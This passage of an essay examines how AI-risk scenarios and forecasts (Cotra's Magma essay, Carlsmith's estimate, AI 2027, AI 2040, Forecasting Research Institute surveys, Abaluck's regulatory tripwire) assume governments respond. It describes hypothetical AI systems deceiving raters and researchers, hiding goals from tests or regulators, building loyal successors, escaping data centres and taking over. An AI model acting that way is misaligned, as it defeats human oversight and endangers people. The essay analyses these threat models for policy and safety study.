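Some proposals do address internal research. Amodei wants a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Kokotajlo suggests capping the share of computing power that companies can use for research, for example at 20%, with the rest serving customers. Either proposal could still be badly designed, but both at least target the right activity.

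A poor rule does less lasting harm in a slow takeoff, because governments have time to replace it. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore have more reason to worry about how well the first rule is targeted, and less reason to accept a weak rule as a start.

### Evidence that would change minds

Both sides of the debate about takeoff speed should be able to learn from events in 2027. If the year ends with neither a superhuman AI researcher nor a deliberate slowdown, Kokotajlo and his colleagues should move towards the gradual view. Another assessment like METR's would provide more evidence, especially if it found progress slowing again even though companies were using more AI in their research.

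Erdil and Barnett should revise their view in the opposite direction if AI systems begin to make important research contributions on their own. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR understood that AI systems could not yet do this in the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Similar acceleration at a second company, or a sharp rise in the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete, would also be a reason for that revision.

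Some people already think the matter is too urgent to wait for such evidence. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano wants to pause the search for better AI algorithms until alignment and security have caught up.

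Evidence about difficulty is harder to get, because a model that behaves well could be safe or hiding something. Researchers could train some models to conceal a goal, mix them with ordinary models, and ask a second team to identify the ones with hidden goals. If the team kept finding nearly all of them as models became more capable, there would be less reason to share Kokotajlo's worry about hidden failures and more reason to think that rules requiring such tests are adequate. If the team began to miss them, passing the same rules sooner would not help much.

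## What published AI scenarios and risk estimates assume about the response

Most people encounter these disagreements about speed and difficulty in a published scenario or risk estimate, whose author has already assumed how governments and companies will behave. Some authors state this assumption in the title, while others leave readers to infer it.

### Cotra's careless company

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* in 2022. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a very wide range of computer tasks while people rate the results. The ratings reward whatever looks good to people, so Alex learns to deceive them when that earns a higher score. Later, many copies of Alex do most of Magma's research, and people can no longer follow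 or correct their work. By then Alex might do better by seizing control than by pleasing its raters.

Cotra makes the technical assumption that this kind of training can produce AI able to transform the world. She also assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could overpower humanity. Finally, she assumes that their safety work is naive, meaning that they make models behave well in everyday use but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

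Cotra therefore estimates the risk under a single, poor response. Anyone who cites her essay as a best estimate still has to judge how likely companies are to behave like Magma. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI held back a model that had failed its safety tests, which is more than naive safety work requires, but "Pacing the Frontier" describes a race very close to the one she assumes.

Reacting to early trouble may not be enough either. Cotra argues that if Magma punishes Alex for small acts of misbehaviour, the training could teach Alex to be patient instead of honest. In that case, Magma's response to one warning sign would make the next one harder to see.

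### Carlsmith's chance of correction

Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy at the time, set out to estimate the unconditional probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in 2021, he divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability |
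|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building an attractive one that will | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
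| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 5%** |

Society's response matters most in the fifth step. There, Carlsmith supposes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and he still gives humanity a 60% chance of keeping or regaining control. If he had put that chance at zero, his total would have been about 13%. Not all of the difference comes from expected human effort, since some power-seeking systems might fail even if people did little to stop them. The response also affects the third and fourth steps, which careful developers could make less likely.

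In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to above 10%. Reviewers who gave their own probabilities for the same six steps reached totals from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 75%. Readers can see which step they disagree with, and one who expects governments to ignore even a trillion-dollar disaster can change the 40% and recalculate.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and described their goal as predictive accuracy. In their story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has handed nearly all of its research to AI by the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and a whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company executives and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a separate ending for each outcome.

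In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The government, afraid of losing to China, deploys the new AI throughout the military and the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and later shuts it down. OpenBrain brings in outside experts and returns to models whose reasoning people can read. The president uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals, so that the company can slow down without losing its lead. Humanity survives, and a small group of people controls a superintelligence.

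The government is actively involved in both endings of *AI 2027*. Even in the race ending, officials sit on the oversight committee, work closely with the company and spend heavily. They fail because they focus on the threat from China rather than the threat from Agent-4. So the scenario is not an example of Barnett's "inattentive humanity", and evidence that governments are paying attention to AI does little to refute it.

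The authors wrote the race ending first, as the continuation they found most plausible, then added a more hopeful branch from the same starting point. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also treats the race as what they expected. He compares the slowdown ending to a desperate last throw in American football, and takes it to show only that things could in theory turn out well. The authors later summarized their prediction as either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which covers both endings.

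Many readers took the date in *AI 2027* as its main claim. When Kokotajlo's timeline grew longer, the Irish Examiner ran the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *AI 2027* had called 2027 a "most likely" guess for when AI could do all coding by itself, and some of its authors expected it later. A change in that guess is not evidence about how the committee in the scenario would vote.

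### What counts as the default

MIRI's 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, says that the "default trajectory" has a high likelihood of catastrophe. It also describes four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI:

- an international halt, which MIRI prefers
- a national project run by the United States
- a light-touch approach much like today's
- a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects

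"Default" could mean only the light-touch approach, in which case news that governments have become much more active should lower a reader's estimate of the risk. It could also mean everything except the halt. The same news should then not necessarily lower the estimate, because even a government that took over AI development completely would still be on the default trajectory.

Kokotajlo uses "do nothing" broadly. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the D in Plan D, one of his team's possible plans, stands for "do nothing" or "default". Under that plan, the American government works with AI companies to build new weapons and robot factories but doesn't slow the companies down.

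### *AI 2040*: a good response by assumption

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo heads, published a second long scenario, this time about what governments should do. *AI 2040* describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen led the work, and his five co-authors include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt.

Larsen's team calls the scenario primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. The team recommends that governments adopt Plan A, but it also predicts what would follow. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that readers should treat everything except the main recommendations as a forecast of what would happen if governments adopted the plan. Cotra's essay is also a conditional forecast, but she assumed a poor response, whereas Larsen's team assumed a good one.

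Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when there is something to gain. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text and co-authored *AI 2027*.

In the scenario, America doesn't respond wisely at first. Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The new president proposes a deal in 2029, when full automation of AI research is only about a year away. China accepts because it shares many of America's worries and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie.

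Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work without trust. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. They pause all new training while they fit existing data centres with devices that allow AI to serve customers but not to train. When research restarts, four principles govern it:

- Countries slow down whenever they need time to be confident that the next step is safe.
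- Companies publish almost all of their AI research.
- Many companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- If the deal collapses, the computing power built under it can be destroyed, so that nobody restarts the race with a larger stock of chips.

In this scenario, America builds new data centres in Mongolia and China builds them in Canada, so that each could seize or destroy the other's without attacking its territory. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in about 2035. Development then pauses while huge numbers of these systems work on alignment under heavy guard.

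Some details of the scenario reflect what the authors think a government that had accepted their advice would probably do with it, rather than what they recommend. For example, every adult American receives a dividend from the profits of automation, starting at $45,000 a year, while people abroad receive an average of $1,200. The authors think this is unfair, and call it a concession to political reality.

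### The odds on each plan

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and it avoids total catastrophe.

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system they wrongly think is safe. He worries about this most in the first years, when regulators have the least experience. The next most likely failure is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. So a good response can become an under-response after governments adopt it.

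*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, gives a slightly lower range for adoption, 3–15%. The range comes from a supplement in which five of the authors estimated the chance of each plan. The supplement uses a stricter definition than "something like it", which may explain the difference. In the same supplement, Lifland estimated how likely each plan is to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI if the United States attempts it from early 2029. The last column below shows his figures as risks of takeover.

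| Plan | What the United States does | Chance it happens | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 3–15% | 28% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 55% |
| C | Has no new regulation, but the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 60% |
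| D | Races at close to full speed | 25–50% | 75% |

The formula for a best estimate gives a takeover risk of about 61% if we use the middle of each range in the table and leave out the remaining 10% or so, which includes an indefinite shutdown. This figure is rough because it combines five people's views about politics with one person's views about the outcome, and Lifland says he is very much not confident in the precise numbers.

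Anyone who assumed Plan D would report 75%, about a quarter higher than the total of 61%. In the earlier invented example, assuming no response more than doubled the estimated risk. The difference is smaller here because Lifland thinks most responses would not help very much. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total by 4.7 points, which would be a large benefit but would leave most of the danger in place. These authors give a high figure partly because they are pessimistic about society, but also because they think alignment is hard and time is short.

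Plan D adds more to humanity's chance of avoiding a takeover than Plan A does, about 10 percentage points compared with 7, because it is so much more likely. That might give someone choosing what to work on a reason to prepare for a race as well as campaign for a deal.

Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. His 28% takeover risk is also well above Kokotajlo's 15%, although a takeover is only one kind of catastrophe. Either they disagree or they have different versions of Plan A in mind, since a real attempt may be much clumsier than the one in the story.

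In an interview reported in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü (*Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*), Kokotajlo gave about a 70% chance that the current path ends in a catastrophe such as extinction. This is consistent with his 15% because the two figures are conditional on different responses. But "the current path" is ambiguous in the same way as "default". If he meant Plan D, his best estimate should be lower than 70%, since he thinks better plans have some chance.

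### Acting out the response

The team also tested its assumptions with about 100 role-playing exercises, which Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours. Most began a few months before companies automated AI research, and players did what they thought their president, company or country would realistically do. Usually the United States and China raced, other countries noticed the danger late, and the public was very angry but achieved little. Leaders often let the situation get out of hand and then tried to shut everything down after an incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, by which time it was usually too late.

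About ten games began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but not always well. In one, governments limited computing power without requiring transparency and made little progress on alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

The games are useful for finding out how a plan might fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it would. The organisers chose when each game started, and a game that starts only months before full automation leaves players little time to respond adequately. One player also decides whether the AI systems are aligned. Real governments had restricted individual models by June 2026, before any emergency like those in the games.

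Kokotajlo has become a little more hopeful about governments. A year or two ago he thought governance was going worse than he had expected and alignment better. In July 2026 he said he would almost say the opposite. The Hugging Face breach was worse than anything in *AI 2027* for that year, but the Trump administration had been more willing to restrain AI companies than he expected. He still thinks a major deal with China is unlikely, and that full research transparency is probably the least likely part of the plan.

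### How readers took it

Many critics said that governments would never do this. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. This is a weak objection to a recommendation, since its authors would agree that such leadership is unlikely. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo said that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about the government's choices. Hobbhahn first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right, but he later decided that this meant the problem was hard.

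Friedman makes a better objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that Plan A treats China and America as if each had the strengths of both. China can direct companies and build quickly, but is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure. America has stronger courts and outside experts, but can't easily command its industry. If Friedman is right, Plan A's predictions are too optimistic as well as its assumption, because governments that sincerely adopted the plan might be unable to carry it out.

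At the other extreme, the reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong post, thinks that fairly competent governments would do something broadly similar. This forecast is also conditional, so what it implies about the actual response depends on how likely governments are to be that competent.

Plan A is intended for future governments as well as current ones. Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point and wants ideas like Plan A to be familiar by then, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*. Milton Friedman made the same argument for having a plan ready before a crisis.

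### Ngo's critique

AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised drafts of the scenario as a paid consultant to the AI Futures Project, which then asked him to publish his remaining objections. He called them "Selective optimism".

Ngo's main complaint is that *AI 2040* is an optimistic forecast, something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. Such a story can show how the parts of a good future might fit together. But readers can't tell whether the authors included an event because they want it, because they don't mind it, or because they thought nothing better was feasible. In the scenario, for example, humanity hands control to AI only two years after alignment becomes a science. Ngo wants a far slower handover, and suspects the authors might too if they thought it possible.

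Ngo also thinks the format could do harm, because deciding how optimistic to make an optimistic forecast is a political choice. The scenario describes five centuries of progress in five years, which is faster than almost anybody wants, including many people who oppose regulation. If even safety advocates seem to ask for this, slower and better outcomes may start to look impossible. Ngo suggested removing every date after the deal. Mowshowitz replies that critics would then have mocked the plan for having no dates, and that any story has to choose one path.

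Readers do confuse the hopes with the predictions, and the team partly admits this. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt a bit bad about it and that the team could have been clearer. Larsen points to a supplement that separates the two, but many readers will never open it. Labeling each major event as a hope or a prediction would have helped more. In *Plan A*, a post about further work, Larsen (2026) asks for a large set of competing scenarios, some predictive and some prescriptive, which would also make the difference easier to see.

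Ngo's second objection is to the assumption that the US and China will race unless a deal prevents it. He expects AI to cause serious political trouble inside both countries long before superintelligence. American politicians would fear what the other party could do with AI, and the Chinese leadership would fear losing control of the population. Both governments might then become cautious for their own reasons. Writers who present the race as inevitable make cooperation look naive, and so make a race more likely. Ngo compares them to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because of abstract reasoning about rivals, though neither superpower ended up attacking the other.

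Larsen answers that people in Washington already think and talk about AI as a race, and that a plan has to acknowledge this. Mowshowitz adds that most readers would have dismissed a scenario without a race as unrealistic.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. American voters and state legislators pushed for limits on AI for domestic reasons, as Ngo would expect, but Trump cited the American lead over China as a reason not to restrict AI. Forecasters should probably treat the race as one likely response among several and assign it a probability, rather than assume it underlies all of them.

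Kokotajlo has moved closer to Ngo's view on one important point. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, which he considers more plausible and a better strategy. China would take a proposal more seriously from a country that had already accepted costly limits. American rules would also bring some benefit immediately, which would matter if takeoff came before the negotiations ended. He credits feedback from various people for the change.

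Ngo's third objection is that *AI 2027* accepts a fast takeoff too uncritically, given that AI has changed the world much less than its test scores would suggest. Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to Ngo's criticisms in general but very unsympathetic to this one. He pointed to his long record of public predictions and to AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than *AI 2027* forecast. He also argued that speeding up AI research is a real effect on the world, and probably the most important one. His answer supports his view of takeoff, but it doesn't show that the United States and China must race.

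### A checklist for readers

Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page that collects published estimates, uses differently shaped markers for figures that rest on different conditions. For scenarios and estimates without such markers, readers can ask:

- Does the author predict the response, assume it or recommend it? Check this for each major event, because one label may not cover the whole work.
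- If the author writes "by default" or "on the current path", which laws and company policies does that include, and as of what date?
- Who behaves unusually well or badly? Look separately at each government, the companies and the public.
- How likely does the author think the assumed response is?
- How much time do people have between the first clear warning and the point of no return, and did the author choose that interval or argue for it?
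- If people do act, what do they act on, and could they carry out the plan with the institutions they have?
- How much risk remains when the response goes well? If the answer is "most of it", the author's pessimism is mainly about the technology.

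## How forecasters ask about the response and score the answers

Asking forecasters about the response and the risk separately can avoid much of the ambiguity of published scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has done this in several surveys. Its panels combine specialists with "superforecasters", generalists who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments.

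### An epidemic with and without safeguards

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then gave new estimates on the assumption that AI had particular abilities, and in some cases that governments and companies had adopted safeguards. The experts' median answers were:

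| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards apply to AI companies and laboratory suppliers. AI companies keep their most advanced models private so that nobody can download and alter them, and they make the models hard to trick into giving dangerous help. Large economies require firms that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

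In the influenza case, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the risk and the safeguards remove 0.85, almost 90% of the increase. The experts evidently thought a good response would work, but these figures don't show whether they expected one. If governments and companies had a 50% chance of adopting the safeguards, the risk would be about 0.8%.

The 0.3% baseline is a best estimate, but it probably relied on a mistake about how soon AI would match the virologists. Most participants expected this only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Readers who know this can adjust their estimate towards the 1.5% figure. If the institute had published only the baseline, readers would know that it was probably too low, but not by how much.

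### Two kinds of warning shot

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would change people's estimates of the risk from AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One was about a warning shot in which AI systems take away people's ordinary rights by 2030. An event would count, for example, if AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or stopped at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts thought human extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened as if it did not.

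Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked about a deadlier warning shot. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%.

Both groups considered "escalating warning shots", in which AI causes two disasters by 2030. The first kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage within three days. The second follows within three years and is at least ten times as large. Participants answered once after about ten minutes and again after about an hour:

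| Group | Time spent | Risk if the disasters happen | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 10 minutes | 37% | 23% |
| Concerned | 1 hour | 17% | 23% |
| Sceptics | 10 minutes | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Sceptics | 1 hour | 1.3% | 0.1% |

After an hour's thought, the concerned group saw the disasters as a reason to worry less, and the sceptics as a reason to worry much more. The sceptics had expected AI to do little harm by 2030 and society to respond well to any early signs of harm. A second, larger disaster would mean they had been wrong about both. The concerned group already expected AI to be dangerous, so they had less to learn about the danger, and they probably hoped so many deaths would force governments to act.

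The experts in *Conditional Trees* may have expected less of a reaction to frozen bank accounts than to mass deaths. People would also find it harder to respond once AI systems controlled their money and elections. But only a handful of experts answered each question, so the difference between the two studies could easily be chance. In the second study, answers after an hour ranged from 6% to 90% even within the concerned group.

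McCaslin and colleagues also had eight superforecasters rate how informative the questions were. A question scores well if its answer would change a forecaster's estimate a lot and if that answer is reasonably likely. In a comparison with popular questions from forecasting websites, the highest-scoring question combined large-scale deaths from AI with an ineffectual response. It was about 6% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. A popular question about restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13% on the same scale. These forecasters would learn much more from society's failure to respond to a disaster than from whether it had adopted a particular policy.

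### Evidence of danger and a spur to action

A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also prompt people to reduce the danger, so it can raise or lower an estimate of the risk.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is hard to control and a 70% chance that it is easy to control. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if it is hard to control and 2% if it is easy. The chance of a warning shot is 50% if it is hard to control and 10% if it is easy.

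The chance of a warning shot is then 22%, made up of 15% from cases where AI is hard to control and 7% from cases where it is easy. A forecaster who sees one should therefore raise the chance that AI is hard to control from 30% to 15/22, or about 68%. The risk of catastrophe would be about 28% if nobody reacted to the warning shot, compared with about 9% if there had been no warning shot.

Now suppose that people do react and halve the risk, from 28% to 14%. Their reaction has helped a great deal, but the risk is still higher than the 9% without a warning shot. People would have to cut the risk by more than two-thirds before a forecaster should give a lower estimate after a warning shot than without one.

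We can't tell from the concerned group's percentages whether they changed their answer after an hour because they came to expect a stronger reaction or because they decided the disasters were weaker evidence of danger than they first thought.

### Why a conditional forecast does not measure what a law achieves

Laws can also be evidence of danger. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if the United States passes strict AI rules by 2030, it may do so because AI has become more frightening. A forecaster could then reasonably give a higher risk if the rules pass than if they don't, and still think the rules help. Most participants seem to have answered this way, taking into account everything they would learn about the world from an event. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore say little about which events participants thought would make AI safer or more dangerous.

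One of their questions about public opinion shows why this caution is necessary. The concerned group put the risk at 25% if at least 15% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem in 2030, and at 20.5% if fewer did. People are more likely to worry about AI if it has already done harm, so the higher estimate is not a reason for governments to keep the public calm.

A panel could isolate the effect of a law by asking forecasters to imagine that a coin toss decides whether it passes. The coin toss carries no information about AI, so any difference between the estimates with and without the law must come from the law. A regulator could actually randomize on a small scale, for instance by choosing at random which AI models to audit first and comparing how many serious faults later appear in those models and in the rest.

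Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, held a workshop in 2023 to forecast the effects of policies with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in AI development. To judge policies on AI hardware, participants forecast how many developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The chance of more than ten was 51% in one case and 68% in the other. The number of developers is practical to measure but only loosely connected to the risk of catastrophe. Five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warns against treating the results as authoritative.

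### What the two groups expected governments to do

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a shorter account of the 2023 study, lists four main reasons why the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about AI. One is how adequately they expect society to respond. A sceptic wrote that people have a much stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the concerned group seemed to think. The sceptics gave about a 20% chance, and the concerned group 4%, that by 2100 people would have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, either because they had agreed not to or because it was too expensive.

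The groups' forecasts about particular laws don't fit this picture so neatly:

| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 10 minutes | 80% | 10% |
| At least 4 of 12 proposed US AI policies are in place | 10 minutes | 65% | 15% |
| At least 5 of the same 12 policies are in place | 1 hour | 36% | 50% |

In their quick answers, the people most worried about AI expected far more regulation than the sceptics did. So a high estimate of the risk does not always come from expecting governments to do little. Many in the concerned group may have expected regulation but thought it would not be enough. Neither group's median estimate of the risk would have changed if the United States had required testing.

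The last two rows are a reason to treat all these numbers cautiously. After more thought, the sceptics raised their estimate from 15% to 50%, even though the second question required an extra policy. They may have found that some of the policies were more likely than they had assumed, but people who study a question for an hour shouldn't normally change their estimate so much.

By the end of the study, six of the 11 concerned participants had lowered their estimates of the risk and none had raised them. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public as a reason. One went from 60% to 30% partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, admitting "I did not really include this as part of my original model". This omission is close to the mistake Schubert describes, but correcting it lowered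 the estimate by only three points.

The same group had often said that particular policies would hardly change their estimates, but some of them then changed their estimates substantially when policymakers began to pay attention. Forecasters apparently don't predict very well how they will react to a response, which is another reason not to rely heavily on conditional forecasts.

### Will a government hold back a new model?

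The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

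Forecasters who expected an early restriction argued that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos showed that dangerous abilities had arrived. They also pointed to the powers the EU would gain in August. Those who expected a later restriction thought that governments would have less reason to act if companies held back models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

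Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the model. Its report left open whether the staggered release of GPT-5.6 would count. The timing fits the question, but the government made a request rather than issuing an order, so the result depends on whether a request is a restriction.

Whatever the ruling, something very close to the event happened 16 days after the survey closed. A 25% chance by 2028, spread evenly over time, is only about 1% a month. This is some evidence that the panel expected governments to act later than they do. But it is a single case, and it came during the alarm over Mythos, when a restriction was probably more likely than in an average month.

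The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
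| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to adopt protective rules before a larger one killed many people.

The assumption fixes the pace of AI but not the response, so each forecast includes whatever response the forecaster expects. A reader can't tell whether someone who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe trusts the technology or governments. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The panel therefore thought a modest warning shot likely and a catastrophe unlikely. This may be because they had some confidence in the response, or because most accidents that kill 50 people could not have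 killed a billion.

An earlier LEAP survey allows a very rough estimate of the overall risk. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, though one reader disputed this interpretation of the answers. The other 49% falls between the two. If the risk in that middle range is also between 2% and 10%, the best estimate of the overall risk for 2100 is about 4% to 8%, so quoting only the 10% would overstate it.

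### What forecasters can score

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

For example, the median concerned participant in the 2023 study gave an 80% chance that the United States would require tests of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. The two forecasts will score 0.04 and 0.81 if it does, and 0.64 and 0.01 if it doesn't. Either way, one question will be weak evidence of either group's skill.

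Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check. If one person puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. That ratio would reach ten only after about 190 years without an epidemic. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to record that they came true.

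Conditional forecasts are also hard to score because the condition may never be met. After an hour's thought, the sceptics gave escalating warning shots a 0.25% chance. If they were right, there is only a one in 400 chance that anyone will be able to check their estimate of the risk after such disasters, so they would probably lose nothing by answering carelessly. Even if the condition is met, people can't observe what would have happened otherwise. If every large economy screens orders for synthetic DNA, nobody will find out how many epidemics there would have been in 2028 without screening.

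Forecasts of laws and restrictions are easier to score because there are many of them, in many countries, and most have a deadline within a few years. Barnett's forecast about deception tests is one, although it may not be settled until 2035. A panel that wants to know whether it expects too little of governments should therefore start with these questions, and word them carefully enough to deal with cases like GPT-5.6.

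Good scores on such questions would not prove that a forecaster is right about catastrophe. More of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions will be settled in 2030. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the institute says it hopes to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years have different views of long-term risks. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust the more accurate group's estimate for 2100 even then.

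### Abaluck's tripwire

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that governments use conditional forecasts to decide when to regulate. Many existing proposals require a company to act once its model has shown a dangerous ability. Abaluck thinks this could be too late, because tests may miss the ability that matters.

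Under his plan, a government agency or an independent body would build forecasting systems out of several advanced AI models. These systems could read but not change the code, training records and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company continued with its plans. If the chance rose above a set level, the regulator would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period.

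Every forecast would need precise terms. In Abaluck's example, the condition is that OpenAI makes a future model, GPT-7, widely available before June 2028 without extra safeguards against biological misuse. The outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause.

This forecast deliberately assumes a poor response, which is right for its purpose. A best estimate would include the chance that the regulator stops the release, so it might look reassuring only because everybody expected the regulator to act.

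However, if the regulator stops the release, the condition is never met and nobody can score the forecast that justified stopping it. Abaluck proposes testing the systems on more frequent events, such as the release dates of new models, the results of unreleased models on standard tests, and minor security incidents. These tests would show whether access to inside information makes forecasts more accurate, but they would be much weaker evidence of accuracy on rare disasters. A system could predict release dates to within a week and still misjudge the probability of a one-in-a-thousand disaster by a factor of ten.

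Abaluck finds that AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, and Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that its professional forecasters also beat AI systems. Abaluck would therefore use superforecasters alongside AI systems until the AI systems catch up. A company, or a model with goals of its own, might also hide information to avoid a pause, so he proposes audits and severe penalties for concealment.

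Abaluck does not say exactly how high the risk should be before a regulator acts, though he thinks a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. He also accepts that regulators would learn more from forecasts of how much each possible rule would reduce the risk. Those forecasts depend heavily on the details of the rule. A high conditional forecast can show that action is needed, but the regulator still has to work out which action to take.

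### Do forecasters expect too little action?

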